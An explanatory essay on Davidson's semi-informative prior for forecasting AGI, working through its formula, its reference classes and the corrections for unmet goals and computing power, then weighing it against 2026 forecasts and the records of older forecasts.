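Davidson treated each calendar year since the Dartmouth workshop as a trial that could have produced AGI and did not. He assumed that every trial has the same unknown chance of success. A forecaster starts with an estimate of that chance and lowers the estimate after each failed year.

Laplace's rule of succession, which Sempere applied to conjectures, is the simplest version. Applied at the time of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, it would have given a 50 percent chance of AGI in the first year and 91 percent within ten. After 64 years without AGI, through the end of 2020, it still gives a 20 percent chance by the end of 2036. Davidson thought even that was too high. Laplace's rule lowers the probability only in response to failures, but anyone in 1956 could have known that ambitious projects seldom succeed in their first year. He compared using the rule to guessing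 that a month-old building will stand for about another month, when most buildings last much longer.

His own version lets the forecaster choose the first-trial probability, written 1/*N*, and a number of virtual successes, which sets how firmly they hold that starting belief. With one virtual success, it is as if they had seen one success in *N* imaginary years of trying. Each real year of failure adds a year to that record, so after *n* failed years the chance of success in the next year is 1/(*N* + *n*). Laplace's rule is the case where *N* is 2.

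The chance of failing again next year is therefore (*N* + *n* − 1)/(*N* + *n*), the chance for the year after is (*N* + *n*)/(*N* + *n* + 1), and so on. When the forecaster multiplies *m* such fractions, everything cancels except the first numerator and the last denominator. Subtracting the result from one gives the chance of success within *m* more years:

*P* = *m*/(*N* + *n* + *m* − 1)

Davidson chose 2036 as his target year so that readers could compare his result with the 2016 forecast by Holden Karnofsky, the head of Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky had put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years above 10 percent. With 64 years without success and 16 remaining, the formula reproduces Davidson's published table.

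| First-trial probability | Calculation | Chance of AGI by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 16/129 | 12% |
| 1/100 | 16/179 | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 16/379 | 4.2% |
| 1/1,000 | 16/1,079 | 1.5% |
| 1/3,000 | 16/3,079 | 0.5% |

With one virtual success, the chance of success reaches 50 percent after *N* − 1 years. The prior also gives substantial probability to very long durations. At 1/300, a forecaster in 1956 would have given a 20 percent chance that AGI would take more than 1,200 years.

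A forecaster who assumes more virtual successes updates more slowly. If the first-trial probability is 1/100 and a century passes without success, the estimate for the next year falls to 1/200 with one virtual success, but only to 1/110 with ten. Davidson explained that many virtual successes would suit a reference class of very similar goals, because the forecaster would then know almost exactly how hard a new one is. He saw no such class for AGI and preferred a value between 0.5 and 1. The choice within that range makes little difference. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, using 0.5 instead of 1 lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2 to 3.6 percent.

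The starting year matters more, at least if it is early enough. Davidson considered 2000, when a computer as powerful as a human brain first became roughly affordable, and 1650, when philosophers began trying to represent rational thought in symbols. At 1/300, the chance by 2036 is 4.8 percent starting from 2000 and 2.3 percent starting from 1650. Starting in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always tried to automate their work, gives 0.2 percent. But that treats a year in the Bronze Age as equal to a year with thousands of AI researchers. When Davidson weighted each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, the whole period from 5000 BC to 1956 counted as only 139 to 220 modern years, and the chance came to about 3 percent.

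### The list of successes

Davidson considered the most relevant reference class to be ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build. The supplement *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying* gives his examples with dates.

| Achievement | From | To | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model of particle physics | 1895 | 1970 | 75 |
| Atom bomb | 1930 | 1945 | 15 |
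| Periodic table | 1789 | 1871 | 82 |
| How DNA carries genetic information | 1927 | 1957 | 30 |
| Reading, writing and editing DNA | 1927 | 2020 | 93 |
| Most of today's classes of antibiotic | 1900 | 1962 | 62 |
| From no powered flight to the moon landing | 1900 | 1969 | 69 |
| From the first general-purpose digital computer to 3 billion internet users | 1945 | 2015 | 70 |
| Solar panels supplying 2.6% of the world's electricity | 1881 | 2017 | 136 |
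| Electrification of the US and Britain | 1880 | 1960 | 80 |
| Steam supplying 80% of US power | 1712 | 1860 | 148 |

Davidson reported 11 examples with a median of 75 years and a mean of 78. The supplement's dates give the same median and mean if DNA is counted twice, as it is here.

Many of these durations do not measure the time from setting a goal to achieving it. The steam and internet entries measure how long a technology took to spread, since nobody was aiming in 1712 to supply four fifths of America's power with steam, or in 1945 to reach 3 billion internet users. The flight entry combines several goals, including the moon landing, which astronauts achieved eight years after President Kennedy set the goal in 1961. With different but equally reasonable milestones, the typical duration could be much shorter than 75 years.

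Taking the list at face value, Davidson thought the first-trial probability might lie between 1/100 and 1/50. His optimistic estimate was 1/50, which gives a 50 percent chance of success within 50 years. His conservative estimate was 1/300, which gives a 25 percent chance within 100 years.

He cut the probability by a factor of three because of the selection bias in the list, and by a further factor of two for everything else. His other reasons were that AGI may be unusually ambitious, that it may require thousands of specialised systems, and that fields that set a goal in advance may succeed less often than fields that explore freely.

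Davidson saw two reasons not to cut the prior further. His model counts only years of sustained effort by a serious field, and researchers seldom work for decades on something hopeless. Most experts also think AGI is feasible. These points have some force, but fusion power has met both conditions for decades and could reasonably appear on a list that included failures.

### Three other reference classes

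Davidson checked the result against three more classes. The table gives his figures and shows how each class deals with failure.

| Reference class | First-trial probability | His view of its value | How it allows for failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technologies a serious field tries to build | 1/300 (conservative), 1/50 (optimistic) | Most informative | By judgement |
| Technologies people were attempting in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 | Weakly informative | Includes unmet goals |
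| Technologies that transform work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative | Includes years without one |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least informative | Includes open conjectures |

Of the technological reference classes, only the class of technologies people were attempting in 2020 includes them whether or not they succeed. Davidson supposed that scientists were working on ten potentially transformative technologies and expected fewer than 0.5 of them to arrive in a ten-year period. This expectation sets an upper limit on the first-trial probability, because a method that predicted many more arrivals would be too optimistic. If each of the ten had already failed for 64 years, as AI had, the limit is 1/127. Lowering the expectation to 0.25 technologies gives 1/327. Both are close to the rounded limits in the table.

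This class avoids survivorship bias, but the 0.5 figure is Davidson's expectation, not a count of what happened. At the looser limit, the ten technologies should have produced only about 0.3 successes by the end of 2026. Davidson thought the class highly relevant in principle but had very little confidence in its numbers.

For the class of transformative technologies, Davidson assumed that two such developments had occurred in history and that the chance of one in any year is proportional to that year's technological progress. AGI is only one of the things that might transform society, so its chance must be lower. The calculation includes every year in which nothing transformative happened, so it doesn't omit failures. Its weakness is the count of two, which Davidson thought might be zero if the developments must match AGI's impact. By Rocke's rule, an estimate from two events has a typical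 error of about 70 percent.

The conjectures supplied the best data, but Davidson doubted that proving a theorem resembles building AGI. He combined the four classes without a formula and settled on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central estimate. He thought others could reasonably differ from his figures by a factor of three in either direction.

### The ancient ambitions

Reviewers suggested other reference classes, including hard business problems and the gap between the first idea for a technology and its realisation, such as from Babbage to Turing for computers. The most pessimistic, which Davidson recorded in a footnote, was extremely hard ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation, mind control, soothsaying, turning lead into gold cheaply, and flying to the moon. Davidson was not sure what first-trial probabilities any of these classes would give.

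His weighted years give a rough answer for the ancient ambitions. If people have pursued all six since 5000 BC, the time before 1956 is worth 168 modern years when weighted by population. The moon landing then took 181 years, and the other five have each gone unmet for 238 years by the end of 2026. This is one success in 1,371 years of trying, or about 1/1,400 per year. The other two weightings give about 1/1,200 and 1/1,700. At 1/1,400, the chance of AGI in the ten years after 2026 is 0.7 percent.

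This list has the opposite fault to Davidson's, because the reviewers were looking for extremely difficult goals. Soothsaying may be impossible, and for most of history no organised field worked on any of the six. Davidson similarly considered whether his method would overstate the chance of someone finding the philosopher's stone, and replied that a forecaster should give such a goal a lower first-trial probability, an earlier start and a larger chance of being impossible. The 0.7 percent figure is therefore best read as the estimate for AGI if it is as far-fetched as these goals, and the existence of human brains is a good reason to think it is not.

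### Adding the unmet goals

Dividing successes by years of trying can replace Davidson's guess about selection bias with an explicit assumption about unmet goals. His data supply 11 successes and a typical duration of 75 years, which this example treats as the average. The successes therefore took 825 years in total, a rate of 11/825, or 1/75 per year. The example assumes the number of unmet goals and that each is 75 years old. The last column applies the formula to the next ten years, after 70 failed years from 1957 to 2026.

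| Unmet goals per success | Years of trying | First-trial probability | Chance of AGI from 2027 to 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 825 | 1/75 | 6.5% |
| One | 1,650 | 1/150 | 4.4% |
| Three | 3,300 | 1/300 | 2.6% |

These figures are illustrative. Dividing the rate by three for selection bias, as Davidson does, is equivalent to assuming two unmet goals of equal age for every success on his list. Assuming three unmet goals per success happens to give his central estimate of 1/300, although he started from 1/50 and had other reasons for choosing a lower rate.

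The correction therefore depends mainly on how many unmet goals to add, which can be roughly estimated from lists that include failures. Kahn and Wiener's innovations had 1.2 misses per success by the panel's count, Boyle's wishes had 0.7 with partial successes counted as unmet, and Sempere's nuclear weapons programmes had 2.1. Applying these ratios to Davidson's 825 years gives first-trial probabilities between about 1/130 and 1/230, and chances of AGI between 3.2 and 4.8 percent. This range is only a rough guide because the three lists differ so much from one another and from AGI.

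The result also depends on how long people pursued the unmet goals. If they gave up after 20 years on average, one unmet goal per success would lower the rate only to 1/95, which gives a 5.7 percent chance of AGI. Three per success would lower it only to 1/135, which gives 4.7 percent. This calculation doesn't count abandonment itself as evidence against a goal, which fits Davidson's definition of a trial but may make the estimates too high.

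Correcting for missing quick successes raises the estimated rate. Suppose the list omits, for each of its 11 achievements, one goal pursued for 75 years without success and one ambitious goal met in ten years. Adding these gives 22 successes in 1,760 years of trying, or 1/80 per year, which is close to the uncorrected rate. The moon landing is an example of such a quick success, but it is unknown whether they are as common as long failures.

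The model can also be fitted to the share of goals that people met within a given period, as Davidson often did. Six of his 11 successes took 75 years or less. If there is one unmet goal per success, people met 6 of 22 goals within 75 years, which requires a first-trial probability of about 1/200 instead of 1/150. If there are three, they met 6 of 44, which requires about 1/480. The chance of AGI falls to 3.6 and 1.8 percent, respectively, so the choice of method can matter nearly as much as the choice between assuming one unmet goal per success and assuming two.

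### Why the forecast moves less than the rate

Going from no unmet goals to three cuts the first-trial probability by a factor of four but the ten-year chance by a factor of only 2.5. The denominator in the formula for the ten-year chance is *N* + 79, where the 79 comes from the 70 failed years and the ten-year window, so when *N* rises from 75 to 300, the denominator rises only from 154 to 379.

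Seventy years of failure lower an optimistic forecaster's estimate for the next year more than a less optimistic forecaster's, which brings the two closer together. An estimate that starts at 1/75 falls to 1/145, a drop of nearly half, while one that starts at 1/300 falls to 1/370, a drop of less than a fifth.

This also caps the ten-year chance after 70 failures at 12.5 percent in this model with one virtual success, however optimistic the starting point. Davidson noted a similar cap of 20 percent for his question about 2036. The forecast has no similar lower limit. Once *N* is far larger than the number of failed years, doubling it almost halves the forecast, so someone who starts at 1/3,000 gets a low forecast because of that starting belief and hardly at all because AI researchers have failed so far.

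A forecaster who can't decide between the three rows of the table could give each equal weight in 1956 and then adjust the weights for how well each row predicted the failures since then. The chance of 70 failures in a row was 51 percent at 1/75, 68 percent at 1/150 and 81 percent at 1/300. The weights become 26, 34 and 40 percent, and the combined forecast is 4.2 percent. Davidson recommended this kind of updating and showed that keeping the weights fixed produces inconsistent probabilities.

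### If AGI might be impossible

Like a cure model, Davidson's model puts an initial weight on AGI being impossible, and that weight rises with each year without AGI. The table shows the effect of a 20 percent weight in 1956.

| First-trial probability | Chance by 2036 if AGI is certainly possible | Chance by 2036 with 20% initial weight on impossible | Weight on impossible by 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
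| 1/1,000 | 1.5% | 1.2% | 21% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 3.2% | 23% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 6.3% | 29% |
| 1/50 | 12% | 7.9% | 37% |
| 1/10 | 18% | 5.9% | 67% |

With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 falls from 4.2 to 3.2 percent, mostly because of the initial 20 percent weight on AGI being impossible. At 1/10, that weight rises so much that the forecast ends up lower than at 1/50. Davidson considered such a large shift implausible and took it as a reason to prefer first-trial probabilities below 1/20.

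The same allowance lowers the three corrected forecasts for 2027 to 2036 from 6.5, 4.4 and 2.6 percent to 4.4, 3.2 and 2.0 percent. Davidson used 10 percent in his central estimate and 20 percent in his most conservative one.

### Does the model count failure twice?

People call AGI ambitious partly because seventy years of work have not produced it. If that impression leads a forecaster to choose a first-trial probability of 1/300 instead of 1/75, and they then lower the estimate again for the seventy failed years, they count the same evidence twice.

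There is some reason to suspect this. The first-trial probability should describe what a sensible person would have believed in 1956, and the organisers of the Dartmouth workshop were much more hopeful than most people are in hindsight. Their proposal predicted a significant advance on at least one of its problems if a selected group of scientists worked together for a summer.

Counting the failed years twice distorts the forecast more when the starting probability is higher. Davidson showed that a person who starts at 1/10 and sees ten failures holds exactly the same beliefs as a person who starts at 1/20 and has seen none. So if a starting probability of 1/300 already accounts for the seventy failed years, the forecaster should set *n* to zero in the formula. The chance for the next ten years is then 10/309, or 3.2 percent, instead of the 2.6 percent that double counting gives. If 1/75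 already accounts for them, the chance is 11.9 percent instead of 6.5, so double counting cuts the forecast almost in half.

The best defence against counting AGI's record of failure twice is to take the first-trial probability from other goals. Davidson's list of durations and the assumed unmet goals both exclude AGI. But someone still has to decide which goals resemble AGI, and a person who compares it with fusion because both have taken so long has already used that record. Davidson also halved his first-trial probability for reasons including AGI's unusual ambition, and this step is open to the same objection. Without the halving, the probability would rise from 1/300 to 1/150 and the ten-year chance from 2.6 to 4.4 percent, so the objection could add up to 1.8 percentage points at his central estimate.

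### What is a "first trial"?

Another objection is that the first trial is not clearly defined and has no sensible probability. A commenter raised it on the forum LessWrong, which also carried Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an explanation of Davidson's model. The commenter added that a first trial could not tell anyone about all future trials in any case, and concluded that the method was useless.

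The name "first-trial probability" causes confusion. Epoch AI gives Davidson's best guess for it as 4 percent, but 4 percent is his probability of AGI by 2036 with calendar-year trials. A first-trial probability of 4 percent would give a 15 percent chance of AGI by 2036.

But *N* can be set from the chance of success over a longer period instead of the first trial, and the length of a trial then no longer matters. Suppose, as in one of Davidson's examples, that a forecaster thinks a field like AI had a 10 percent chance of success in its first 20 years. This requires a first-trial probability of 1/181 with yearly trials, or 1/2,161 with monthly trials. After 70 years of failure, the chance of success in the next ten years is 10/260 with yearly trials and 120/3,120 with monthly trials, both of which are 3.8 percent. Under Laplace's rule, the result does depend on trial length, because the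 rule assigns 50 percent to the first trial however long it is. Its chance of AGI within the first ten years is 91 percent with yearly trials and 99 percent with monthly ones.

The first-trial probability is therefore shorthand for a belief about the chance of success over decades. A person who rejects the question "What was the chance of AGI in 1957?" can still ask how often fields of this kind succeed within 20 or 100 years. That question can be answered in principle, but Epoch AI stresses that the answer depends heavily on which past cases the forecaster chooses.

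The commenter's complaint that the trials are not alike has more merit. AGI was far less likely in 1957 than in 1990, because there had been no time to build anything that complicated. Davidson tested this by supposing that AGI requires several independent achievements, each with its own trials, which makes success almost impossible at first and more likely later. He kept the chance of success within the first century the same. The chance by 2036 then rose from 4.2 percent to 5.4 percent with two achievements and to 6.9 percent with a hundred, because probability moved from the early years to later ones. When he required the achievements to come in a fixed order, the early chances stayed low for longer, but after about 50 years the yearly chance of success was again within a factor of two of the simple model's.

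Those results depend on not knowing how many achievements remain. If a forecaster knew that three independent achievements were still missing after 64 years of work on each, the chance of completing all three by 2036 would be below 1 percent, even under Laplace's optimistic rule. Davidson put that calculation in an appendix because it depends on judgements about the state of AI research that his prior was meant to leave out.

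## How much does this prior matter beside direct evidence?

Davidson's calendar-year model gives 1957 the same weight as 2026, although AI research now uses far more people and computing power. He therefore also counted trials by the work of AI researchers and by computing power. His central estimate of the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 was 4 percent with calendar years, 8 percent with researchers' work, and 15 percent with computing power.

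### Counting effort instead of years

When Davidson measured trials by research effort, he defined each one as a 1 percent increase in the total researcher-years ever spent on AI. He used percentages because he did not know even roughly how much work AGI would take. Someone who can't tell whether it needs a million researcher-years or a billion has no reason to think that going from one million to two million is less likely to produce AGI than going from 100 million to 200 million.

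If the total grows by a steady percentage, every year contains the same number of trials, so the model works like the calendar-year one except that each year can count for more or less than one year. Davidson set the rate by comparing AI with ordinary research. The effective number of researchers in the United States grew by 4.3 percent a year from 1930 to 2014, and he assumed that a field growing at that rate would have the same chances as in the calendar-year model. For AI he used 11 percent, because the number of peer-reviewed AI papers had grown about that fast for twenty years. Each calendar year of AI research therefore counts for about two and a half ordinary years.

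The 64 years of failure to 2020 become 160 trials, and the 16 years from then to 2036 become 40. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the formula from the previous section gives 40/499, or 8 percent, instead of 16/379, or 4.2 percent. Past failures and future trials are multiplied by the same factor, but the forecast still rises because the 300 in the denominator stays the same. A first-trial probability of 1/50 raises the forecast proportionally less, from 12 to 16 percent, and no steady rate of growth can lift it above the 20 percent cap that Davidson noted for calendar years.

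Counting trials by computing power can raise that cap, because growth in computing power may speed up. A trial is then a 1 percent increase in the largest amount of computation used to develop an AI system. Davidson estimated that the price of computation fell by a factor of 100 billion between 1956 and 2020. He assumed that spending on the largest system rose over the same period from a notional $1 to $4.6 million, the approximate cost of training OpenAI's GPT-3. Together, these changes increased the largest amount of computation by nearly 18 factors of ten in 64 years. He expected the price to fall another hundredfold by 2036. If spending also reached $100 billion, the 16 years to 2036 would contain 6.3 of the 24 factors of ten since 1956, which would make the new cap 26 percent. If spending reached only $100 million, the cap would be 16 percent.

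The 15 percent also depends on when the count starts. Davidson put half the weight on models that start it when developers first used as much computation as it would take to run a human brain for two weeks. He treated that amount as the minimum needed to debug an AGI. Those models disregard nearly all of AI's failures. Without them, his central estimate based on computing power was 12 percent.

He weighted the three ways of counting equally, assigned a 10 percent probability to AGI being impossible, and arrived at 8 percent overall. He also calculated in advance that another five years without AGI would lower that figure to 4.6 percent.

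### What companies have spent since

For his overall estimate, Davidson used $1 billion as the cost of the largest training run by 2036. His deliberately low guess was $100 million and his high one was $100 billion. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts estimates that the most expensive run as of July 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4 in 2023, so spending passed Davidson's low guess about ten years early. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's inputs, found that the cost of the largest runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, which would take it past $1 billion by 2027. If the largest run cost $500 million in 2026, an assumed figure within the charted range, the cost would reach $100 billion in about six years at the same growth rate.

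Companies' total spending on computing is much larger and is not comparable with Davidson's figures. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of the models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure rose from $433 million in the whole of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (You, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). OpenAI committed to about $50 billion for 2026. Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion, according to the filing for its share offering (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

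If final training runs stayed at a tenth of the research budget, a $100 billion run would need a budget of about a trillion dollars. Davidson thought such a run plausible only if earlier systems had earned a great deal of money. Epoch AI judged in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle, although the leading companies plan to spend well beyond their profits.

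This model counts past growth in computation as failed trials, so fast spending does not simply raise the forecast. If the largest run costs $500 million in 2026, as before, and Davidson's price decline is spread evenly, computation has grown by 2.8 factors of ten since 2020. His low scenario allowed 3.3 by 2036, so most of that growth has already happened. The forecast for the next ten years depends on how much growth is left. Its cap is 15 percent if the largest run costs $100 billion in 2036, and 7 percent if it costs $1 billion. The cap is 12.5 percent if trials are counted in calendar years.

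### Updating the prior with evidence

All these figures deliberately leave out evidence about what AI systems can do. A forecaster adds that evidence afterwards, which is easiest using odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the strength of the evidence, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if AGI arrives within ten years than if it doesn't.

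With no unmet goals counted, the prior for 2027 to 2036 was 6.5 percent, or odds of 10 to 144. If AI systems as good as today's are 20 times as likely when AGI is that near as when it isn't, the odds become 200 to 144, or 58 percent. The factor of 20 is an assumption, not a measurement. With three unmet goals for every success, the prior was 2.6 percent, or 10 to 369, and the same evidence raises it to 200 to 369, or 35 percent.

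| Assumed strength of the evidence | No unmet goals | One per success | Three per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5% | 4.4% | 2.6% |
| 5 times likelier if AGI is near | 26% | 19% | 12% |
| 20 times | 58% | 48% | 35% |
| 100 times | 87% | 82% | 73% |

Going from no unmet goals to three divides the odds by about 2.6 in every row, while raising the strength of the evidence from 5 to 100 multiplies them by 20. Disagreement about whether the evidence is worth 5 or 100 therefore matters much more than disagreement about the missing failures. But at a strength of 20, correcting for those failures still determines whether AGI within ten years is more likely than not.

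Forecasters can easily overstate the strength of direct evidence by counting the same thing more than once. The same improvement in the underlying models produces gains in coding ability, mathematical results and company revenue, so the second and third add much less evidence than the first. Giving each a factor of five and multiplying them to get 125 would therefore overstate their combined strength. Davidson's 15 percent already takes growth in computing power into account, so a forecaster who starts from it and then treats new data centres as further evidence would count that growth twice.

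### The November 2026 forecast

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, all predict in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026) that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather have only its AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without any AI. They also put the chance of AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. The forecast for 2027 assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

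Lifland and colleagues' main evidence came from METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would be unsurprising, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues estimate from this that AI sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at under 4 percent. They say they published in a hurry and may have made modelling errors, though they doubt any would change the main conclusion.

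The prior chance of AGI in 2027 alone is 1/145 assuming no unmet goals and 1/370 assuming three per success. Raising it to 35 percent takes evidence that is about 80 times likelier if AGI is a year away than if it isn't under the first assumption, and 200 times likelier under the second. Raising it to 65 percent takes ratios of about 270 and 690. These ratios are, if anything, too low, because beating top experts is at least as hard as the human-level performance in the definition of AGI. Evidence this strong is possible. For example, a laboratory would be extremely unlikely to hand most of its research to machines if AGI were decades off. But one organisation's estimate of one company's pace, with a range that goes as low as 1.3, isn't strong enough evidence on its own.

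Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80 percent. Researchers need computers to test their ideas, and a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy more computing for them. In his formula, progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times computing to the power 0.45, so doubling labour alone speeds up progress by 46 percent, while doubling both doubles it. Once he allows for the extra computing, AI's share of the speed-up falls below half. If progress has doubled overall, an 80 percent share means that AI alone speeds it up by a factor of about 1.7 (two to the power 0.8), which matches the figure in the November update. A share below half means a factor of less than 1.4.

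The group's dates have also moved several times in a year. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the pace in their scenario, *AI 2027*, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent. By April, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that a company would choose over all its human programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In November the group judged the speed-up from AI to be five months ahead of the scenario. Forecasters should revise often when strong evidence keeps arriving, but this also means that the group's forecast for 2027 could look quite different by the spring.

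### How older forecasts have fared

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament in which 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions, and 89 experts in various fields argued about long-range risks. Hadshar reports their forecasts in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, and the table compares them with the forecast from November 2026.

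| Who and when | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, October 2022 | The philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | 1% by 2030, 21% by 2050 |
| Superforecasters, October 2022 | One system passes four tests, including a two-hour conversation with judges trying to expose it as a machine | Even chance by 2060 |
| Nine AI experts, October 2022 | The same four tests | Even chance by 2046 |
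| Superforecasters, winter of 2022–23 | Cheap AI can fully replace human labour, or changes society as much | 13% by 2070 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |

Differences in definition account for part of the spread. The superforecasters gave a higher chance to Bostrom's affirmation by 2050 than to cheap replacement of human labour by 2070, although the two goals sound alike. Hadshar calls their views inconsistent.

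At 1/300, Davidson's prior would have given a 2 percent chance by 2030 and 7 percent by 2050, counting from the end of 2022. The superforecasters were below it for 2030 and well above it for 2050, so they were doing more than applying a historical rate. They evidently thought that the AI of 2022 was still far from the goal but was progressing towards it. They stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

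The other well-known forecast of that period came from Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Davidson's. In 2020 she estimated how much computation AGI would need, using the human brain and biological evolution as guides, and how fast the supply would grow. Her central date for AGI was in the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reviews what went wrong. Cotra, and Davidson in a separate 2023 model, expected effective computation (computation adjusted for better algorithms) to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. They were close on spending and chip prices, but they expected algorithms to improve by about 30 percent a year, and the actual rate was about 200 percent. When John Crox reran Davidson's model in 2025 with Epoch AI's measurements, the predicted date of AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

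Much of that error comes from a single study of how much computation a program needs to recognise images as well as a 2012 program did. Cotra based her rate of improvement mainly on this study, then lowered it because she thought the task too narrow. Astral Codex Ten points out that progress on an easy task slows once researchers have found the obvious improvements, so the study understated progress on hard tasks. Davidson's 2021 prior used the same finding to estimate the value of computing relative to research, but the finding affects that result far less because no single parameter determines the date.

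Crox could test the forecasts fairly because the quantities he checked could have come out above or below them. Forecasts of AGI by a given date can't be tested this way yet, because they can come true before that date but can't fail before it. This is the surprisingly-early bias.

### How much weight history deserves

People who give the historical rate little weight can cite Davidson, who wrote that his prior is not useful when better evidence is available, such as Apple's announcement of an iPhone's release date. The prior is also of little use when people can measure how far they have come and how fast they are moving, as engineers can with the number of transistors on a chip. The methods that Lifland and colleagues list extrapolate how much AI speeds up researchers and what share of research tasks it does, and none uses the history of other technologies. The models they consulted include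 a later one by Davidson on how fast AI might improve once it does its own research.

The historical record also offers little evidence about technologies that help to build themselves. AI already does part of the work of improving AI, whereas a better fusion experiment does not design the next reactor. In 2026, AI systems settled famous mathematical problems, which many people had expected to happen late, if at all. Forecasters who stayed close to past rates would have been surprised repeatedly since 2020, each time because progress was faster than they had predicted.

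The argument for relying on history starts with the difficulty of measuring how much progress remains. Extrapolating transistor counts works because forecasters know what count they are waiting for. The AI Futures Project used to extrapolate the length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) listed among the method's "huge weaknesses" that nobody knows what length would amount to full automation of coding, or whether any finite length would. The project's newer measures are closer to what it wants to predict, but extrapolating them still assumes that the last tasks will be as easy to automate as the earlier ones were.

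Some teams in the 2022 tournament made the same objection, arguing that diminishing returns may make the last part very hard. They added that people have a poor record of forecasting advanced AI, citing failed predictions by Ray Kurzweil and others. Fusion power and flying cars also seemed within reach in the 1950s, and the public still uses neither. Showing that a machine works does not test its cost, reliability or convenience. AGI could stall in the same way on the awkward tasks that "virtually any" includes.

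Both arguments are about the strength of the evidence, and history affects our estimate of that strength as well as the prior. Impressive systems are strong evidence that AGI is near only if they seldom appear when it is far away. Suppose the chance of seeing systems like today's is 80 percent if AGI is less than ten years away and 4 percent otherwise. The evidence then has the strength of 20 used above. If technological goals often look close and then take decades more to reach, the 4 percent might be 16 percent, which lowers the strength to 5 and the forecasts from 58 and 35 percent to 26 and 12 percent.

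To estimate that second chance, we would need a list of goals that well-informed people at the time thought were nearly met, and a record of how long each one then took. The data sets of conjectures, research fields and weapons programmes record when people started and finished, but not how close they seemed to finishing along the way. A list made from memory would favour goals such as fusion and flying cars, which come to mind because they stalled, over goals that looked close and were met two years later.
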